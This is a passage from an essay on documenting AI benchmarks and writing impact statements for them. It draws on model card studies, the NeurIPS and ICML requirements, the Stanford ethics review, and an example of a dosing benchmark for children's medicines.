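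Most of the facts in the specific version were already available. AIR 2024 clearly identifies its source documents, and Yu and colleagues gave it full marks for stating whose values define harm. The benchmark fully met only seven of the audit's 37 items, partly met 15 and missed 15. Several of the missing or incomplete items, such as confidence intervals and a list of excluded risks, would take little effort to add. A review date is harder to add because someone has to commit to doing the review.

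### Whether documentation changes what readers choose

The closest thing to an experiment on this concerns model cards. Liang and colleagues picked 42 popular models on Hugging Face that had little or no documentation, and one of the researchers wrote a detailed card for each, at an average of about 600 words and 40 minutes' work. They compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with downloads of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. Their estimate of the effect is a difference between differences:

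$$\hat{\beta}_3 = \big(\bar{Y}_{\text{new card, after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{new card, before}}\big) - \big(\bar{Y}_{\text{control, after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control, before}}\big)$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is average weekly downloads relative to each model's earlier level. As a hypothetical example, if downloads rose by 25% for models with new cards and by 10% for the others, the estimated effect would be 15 percentage points. Subtracting the second difference removes changes that affected all the models, such as a busy month on the site. Liang and colleagues describe the increase they found as moderate.

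So documentation can affect behaviour, but a rise in downloads is a poor measure of better decisions. A model card that clearly explains a model's limitations should put some people off. The increase may only mean that a well-written card makes a model look trustworthy. If benchmark cards work the same way, a polished card could increase the use of a benchmark in settings it doesn't suit.

Studies of benchmark documentation have so far relied on people's opinions. Sokol and colleagues showed sample cards to potential users and asked benchmark authors to check cards for their own work, and both groups responded favourably. People interviewed for *Evaluation Cards* were also positive, one because it saves time. A systematic usability study is planned. These reactions are encouraging, but they don't show whether the cards change readers' choices.

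Researchers could test this directly with a simple experiment. They could describe a deployment to people who buy software for hospitals, offer them two benchmarks, only one of which is suitable, and randomly give half of them the specific entry and half the vague one. If 50% of buyers choose correctly with the vague entry and 70% do with the specific one, about 93 people per group would give the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Until someone runs this experiment, the case for documenting values rests mainly on the argument that readers can't take account of choices they don't know about.

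### When documentation becomes box-ticking

Critics can fairly object that creators will fill in the fields without thinking about them, or leave template text in place, as many developers did in the model cards that Rao and colleagues studied. Measurement can make this worse. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) used yes/no questions to check whether model documentation covered certain topics, and acknowledged that this does not show whether the information is complete or correct. A count of how many benchmarks state their limitations has the same drawback, because the vague version of the AIR 2024 entry would get a yes on nearly every line.

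*BetterBench* concedes that benchmark creators could raise their scores by concentrating on the easy practices, but argues that a benchmark which follows only those is still better than one that follows none. This is convincing for practices such as commenting code and giving a contact address, but less so for statements about values. A hospital that finds the field for out-of-scope uses empty knows that it must investigate, but if the field contains a reassuring platitude, the hospital may think that somebody has already done so.

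Automation solves part of the problem. Of the 639 model cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 appeared to get it from software that builds models and writes part of the card. Liang and colleagues welcome this, since the software tracks carbon emissions that few developers would have calculated themselves. But software can't discover why a benchmark's creators decided that an ambiguous answer was as bad as a harmful one. If they never wrote down their reasons, a language model that compiles a card from their paper can only leave the field blank or make something up. The *Evaluation Cards* website at least shows which fields are blank, and it assigns no grades or pass marks, which reduces the incentive to fill them with padding.

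Hospitals that share a benchmark can check their documentation for padding in an afternoon by giving it to a colleague who has never seen the benchmark, describing three decisions, and asking which ones the score can support. If the colleague would use a refusal rate to approve a chatbot for patients, the hospitals should rewrite the documentation.

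## Impact statements for benchmarks

An impact statement describes the likely effects of a piece of research on people and society. For a benchmark, it predicts what will happen if people adopt the benchmark and act on its scores, whereas good documentation explains the choices its creators have already made. Suppose a group of hospitals publishes a set of questions about medicine doses for children. The documentation would list the 40 medicines that the questions cover. The impact statement would add that vendors will probably put less work into other medicines, so a parent who asks about one of those may get worse advice from the top-ranked model than from the runner-up.

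### What conferences require

Research funders asked about social effects long before conferences did, but mostly about positive ones. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) makes this point about several public funders, including the US National Science Foundation, which judges applications partly on their "broader impacts". Because the criteria emphasise benefits to society, applicants have little incentive to mention harm.

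In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a section on its potential impact, both good and bad. The section didn't count towards the page limit, and researchers doing theoretical work could write that it wasn't applicable. The penalty for a poor statement was unclear. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) point out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that the conference said it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but also that it might reject one on ethical grounds.

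The organisers dropped the separate section a year later, after researchers asked for more guidance and more flexibility. They introduced a checklist that included a question about whether the paper discussed potential negative effects. Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit. The conference allowed an extra page to make up for this, but Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) note in *AI Ethics Statements* that researchers could use it for other material.

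The 2026 rules come from the NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook, the separate NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines for evaluations and datasets, and the call for papers of ICML, another leading machine learning conference.

| Submission | What researchers must provide | Does it use up pages? | Power to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, main track | A completed checklist; no separate impact section | Yes, if they discuss harms in the paper | NeurIPS can reject work that violates its code of ethics |
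| NeurIPS, new datasets in the evaluations track | The checklist, plus a data file that describes biases, limits, intended uses and social impact | The data file does not | Empty or placeholder entries can lead to rejection without full review |
| ICML | A separate impact statement | No | Programme chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases; ethics reviewers cannot |

ICML's requirement, which looks the strictest, has a large exemption. Researchers can copy a stock sentence if the likely effects of their work are those already well established for machine learning in general. It says there are many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This is fair for some research. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), a theoretical paper with a completed NeurIPS checklist, reports no known direct path from its results to any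 specific benefit or harm. That claim is harder to believe of a benchmark, because people publish benchmarks so that others will compare systems and choose between them.

*Tool-Genesis* (2026), a preprint that introduces a benchmark for AI agents, has ICML's unedited instructions where its impact statement should be. One preprint doesn't show how often this happens, but the NeurIPS rule on placeholder text should catch lapses like this.

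In 2026, NeurIPS made entries on biases, limits, intended uses and social impact mandatory in the data file it already required for each new dataset. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) announced the change as a way to reduce misuse and misleading conclusions. In NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for these entries, dataset creators list the tasks a dataset was not designed for and the conditions under which it is expected to fail. Reviewers also have to check which claims the dataset can support. This is close to what a hospital needs, but the rule applies only to new datasets, so it may not cover a benchmark built entirely from old ones.

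### What researchers wrote in 2020

NeurIPS briefly required impact statements, and Ashurst and colleagues collected them from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, with a median of 138. About 10% of papers in effect opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable". Engagement depended heavily on the paper's subject.

| Main subject of the paper | Opted out | Average length in words |
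|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |

Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms to compare how much attention impact statements gave to good and bad effects. Words for "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and words for "negative" 3.6 times. Words for "strength" (1.3) were about twice as common as words for "limitation" (0.6), and only 37% of statements contained any word for a limitation. They call this a crude measure, with good reason, since someone who writes that a method could help hospitals has described a benefit without using any synonym for "positive".

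Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 impact statements. The most common theme was efficiency (30%), which researchers often presented as good in itself without explaining who would benefit. Bias came up in 24%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and effects on work in 6%. Some statements denied any harm, including one that claimed "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". Others listed benefits and ended with a brief caveat, such as that any method of this type could have military uses. Nanayakkara and colleagues counted the topics but not how many statements left out harms, so we don't know how common these habits were.

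A few statements were specific enough to be useful. One team had built an algorithm to help community health workers plan interventions. In its statement, the team warned that a worker's data-entry mistake could lead to a wrong recommendation, and that employers might replace the workers with automated calls and texts. A clinic could act on both warnings, for example by checking the data entry, but could not act on the caveat about military uses.

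In a survey of 50 researchers that both studies cite, most spent less than two hours on their impact statement. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, accompanied OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. That team included people who worked mainly on analysing ethical questions, and few benchmark creators can spare anyone for that work.

### Review with funding at stake

Stanford University asks for a statement much earlier and ties funding to it. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the university's Ethics and Society Review, which requires applicants to a participating grant programme to submit an account of their project's risks to society and their plans to reduce them. If the programme wants to fund the project, at least two members of an interdisciplinary panel read the account. They can approve it, ask for changes or, as a last resort, recommend against funding. The programme holds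 back the money until the review is complete.

Reviewing a proposal for AI tutors, the panel pointed out that a system trained to keep pupils engaged over the long term might concentrate on those who were easiest to retain and neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers committed to testing the system with diverse groups and working with experts in educational equity. A benchmark that scored tutors by average retention would create the same danger, and its creators could still change the metric at the proposal stage. By the time they submit a paper to a conference, they have usually written the items, paid the labellers and tested the models.

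The first year covered 41 proposals, 35 of them for small "seed" grants.

| Result | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Panel asked for a further response | 16 of 41 | All proposals |
| Panel raised an issue the researchers had missed | 26 of 35 | Seed proposals |
| Researchers would submit to the review again | 100% | Survey; researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects replied |
| Review influenced the project's design | 58% | Same survey |
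| Researcher could name a concrete change | 4 of 16 | Interviews |

The 26 of 35 figure is the strongest result because it comes from the panel's written comments rather than opinions of the process. The 58% figure is much less certain. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95% interval of 37% to 77%, and people may say that a review influenced them when it only made them think. Six more interviewees expected changes but were too early in their projects to name any. Bernstein and colleagues had no record of the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few researchers had applied because of the review. Nobody measured whether the finished projects did less harm.

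The 100% includes researchers who would go through the review again only if they had to. They made up 37% of those whom the panel had not asked for a further response, and many of them would probably not take part in a voluntary scheme.

The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals, but the commitments it obtained are evidence that its review was more than a formality. Those commitments are useful only if someone checks them later, and Stanford planned to examine them each year with the grant report.

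By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in research funds, according to Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias was a concern in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, and users misapplying or misinterpreting a tool in 23%. Benchmark creators should probably focus most on misapplication and misinterpretation, since a benchmark can do a lot of damage when buyers read too much into its scores.

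Conferences would probably find it hard to copy the whole process. In Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, one of the founders names scale as the biggest challenge. NeurIPS accepted over 40 times as many papers in 2020 as the panel reviewed in its first year. A funder that pays for a handful of benchmarks could copy the process quite easily.

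### A statement that stops at the benefits

*BenchBrowser*, which introduces a tool for searching benchmark items, has a two-paragraph impact statement. Most of it clearly explains the benefits to practitioners, who can quickly inspect the items behind a score, find out why benchmarks disagree, and treat claims about models with more caution. The statement ends, "We do not anticipate any negative ethical impacts of this work."

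This is much better than a stock sentence, and the tool is hardly dangerous. But the paper's own results suggest that the tool could mislead its users through misplaced confidence in the evidence it retrieves.

Twenty items on the right subject may not make a good test, though a buyer may assume that they would. In the paper's experiments, items that people had judged relevant sometimes ranked models very differently from a benchmark designed for the same use. For questions about Hinduism, some models that led on a dedicated multiple-choice test came close to last on retrieved items that asked them to complete a passage. Relevance is also hard to judge. The correlation between the AI judge's ratings and people's ranged from 0.15 to 0.50 across the sets of queries, and people often disagreed about whether an item was fully or only partly relevant.

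A fuller statement could therefore warn that some buyers will choose the wrong model because the retrieved items look convincing, and that much of the harm will fall on their customers or patients. It could add that a vendor might repeat a search until it finds items on which its own product wins, then present them as a neutral test. It could advise buyers to read the items, note how each one is scored and try the leading models on some of their own cases. The paper already contains nearly all the evidence for these points, so adding them would take a few sentences and no new research.

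### What a useful statement contains

Five entries would cover what a hospital most needs to know. The examples are for the invented benchmark of children's dosing questions.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected users and decisions | Hospitals will use it to shortlist models that draft replies for pharmacists. Some will be tempted to use it to approve models that write to parents directly, which it can't support. |
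| Who gains and loses from each type of error | If a bad model scores well, children get wrong doses and the vendor gains sales. If a good model scores badly, its vendor loses sales and parents wait longer for answers. |
| Likely gaming | Vendors will train on similar questions and neglect medicines that the benchmark leaves out. |
| Alternatives considered | A pilot in each hospital would be more realistic, but small hospitals can't afford one. Publishing a pass mark instead of a ranking would give vendors less reason to chase small gains. |
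| Signs that would justify withdrawal | Scores keep improving while the rate of harmful drafts in member hospitals doesn't. |

The second entry deserves the most care because the two errors harm different people. Vendors will complain loudly if the benchmark fails a good model, but the benchmark's creators may never hear about a child who gets a wrong dose because the benchmark passed a bad model. If the creators set the threshold in response to complaints, it will tend to drift in the vendors' favour.

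The last entry needs a number, fixed in advance, or the creators will always find a reason to wait another year. Suppose that 3% of a typical model's answers on the benchmark are harmful, and that clinicians find harm in 6% of its drafts for real messages. Two years later the benchmark rate has halved. If the rate in use has halved too, clinicians who review 1,000 drafts should find about 30 harmful ones, and there is less than a 1% chance that they will find 45 or more. If the rate in use hasn't changed, the chance is about 98%. The creators could therefore promise to suspend the ranking if a review of 1,000 drafts finds at least 45 harmful ones. (If the rate had fallen only to 4.5%, the result would be close to a coin toss, and a group that wanted to catch that case would need to review more drafts.)

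### Forecasts and candour

One objection to impact statements is that researchers can't predict what strangers will do with their work. There is good evidence that researchers miss ethics issues. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) examined 4,936 proposals for European research grants. Applicants listed about 8,000 ethics issues, while expert reviewers listed about 18,300. The gap overstates the usual problem, because the sample contains only proposals that the experts approved with conditions. Most of the issues also concerned the conduct of the research, such as personal data and safety, rather than its later effects.

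But the experts read the same proposals before the research began, as Stanford's panel did, and they foresaw what the applicants missed. This is a reason to show draft statements to outsiders rather than abandon statements altogether. The dosing benchmark's creators could ask a pharmacist, a parent and someone who has worked for a vendor to spend an hour each on the draft.

Impact statements will not predict every effect. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that review before a project starts has become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers, and that institutions should also review projects afterwards. A benchmark's creators can do the same by comparing their impact statement with the benchmark's actual effects each time they update its items. Even a wrong forecast is useful if it helped people decide what to measure.

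The second objection, that researchers have reason to understate harm, is harder to answer. In the early days of the Stanford review, researchers named risks and then argued that they were unlikely. The organisers responded by asking for specific measures against each risk, which gives researchers less reason to play it down. NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward openness about limitations and negative effects, though a particular reviewer may not do so. Making researchers' answers public may also help. EMNLP, a language-technology conference, has published completed responsibility checklists with papers since 2025, as ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) explains. However, publication could also make the answers blander, because rivals and critics will read them.

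Dropping impact statements wouldn't make papers neutral. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) argues that readers tend to assume machine learning research will be useful or ethically beneficial even if a paper makes no such claim. A hospital that finds a benchmark called "medical safety" is likely to assume using it makes patients safer, even if its creators wrote nothing about patients.

The most promising remedy is to end the creators' sole control over the section on harm. Hospitals that commission a benchmark could withhold the final payment until an independent reviewer has added to the list of people who might be harmed. They could publish the additions under the reviewer's name, and the creators could reply to them but not delete them.
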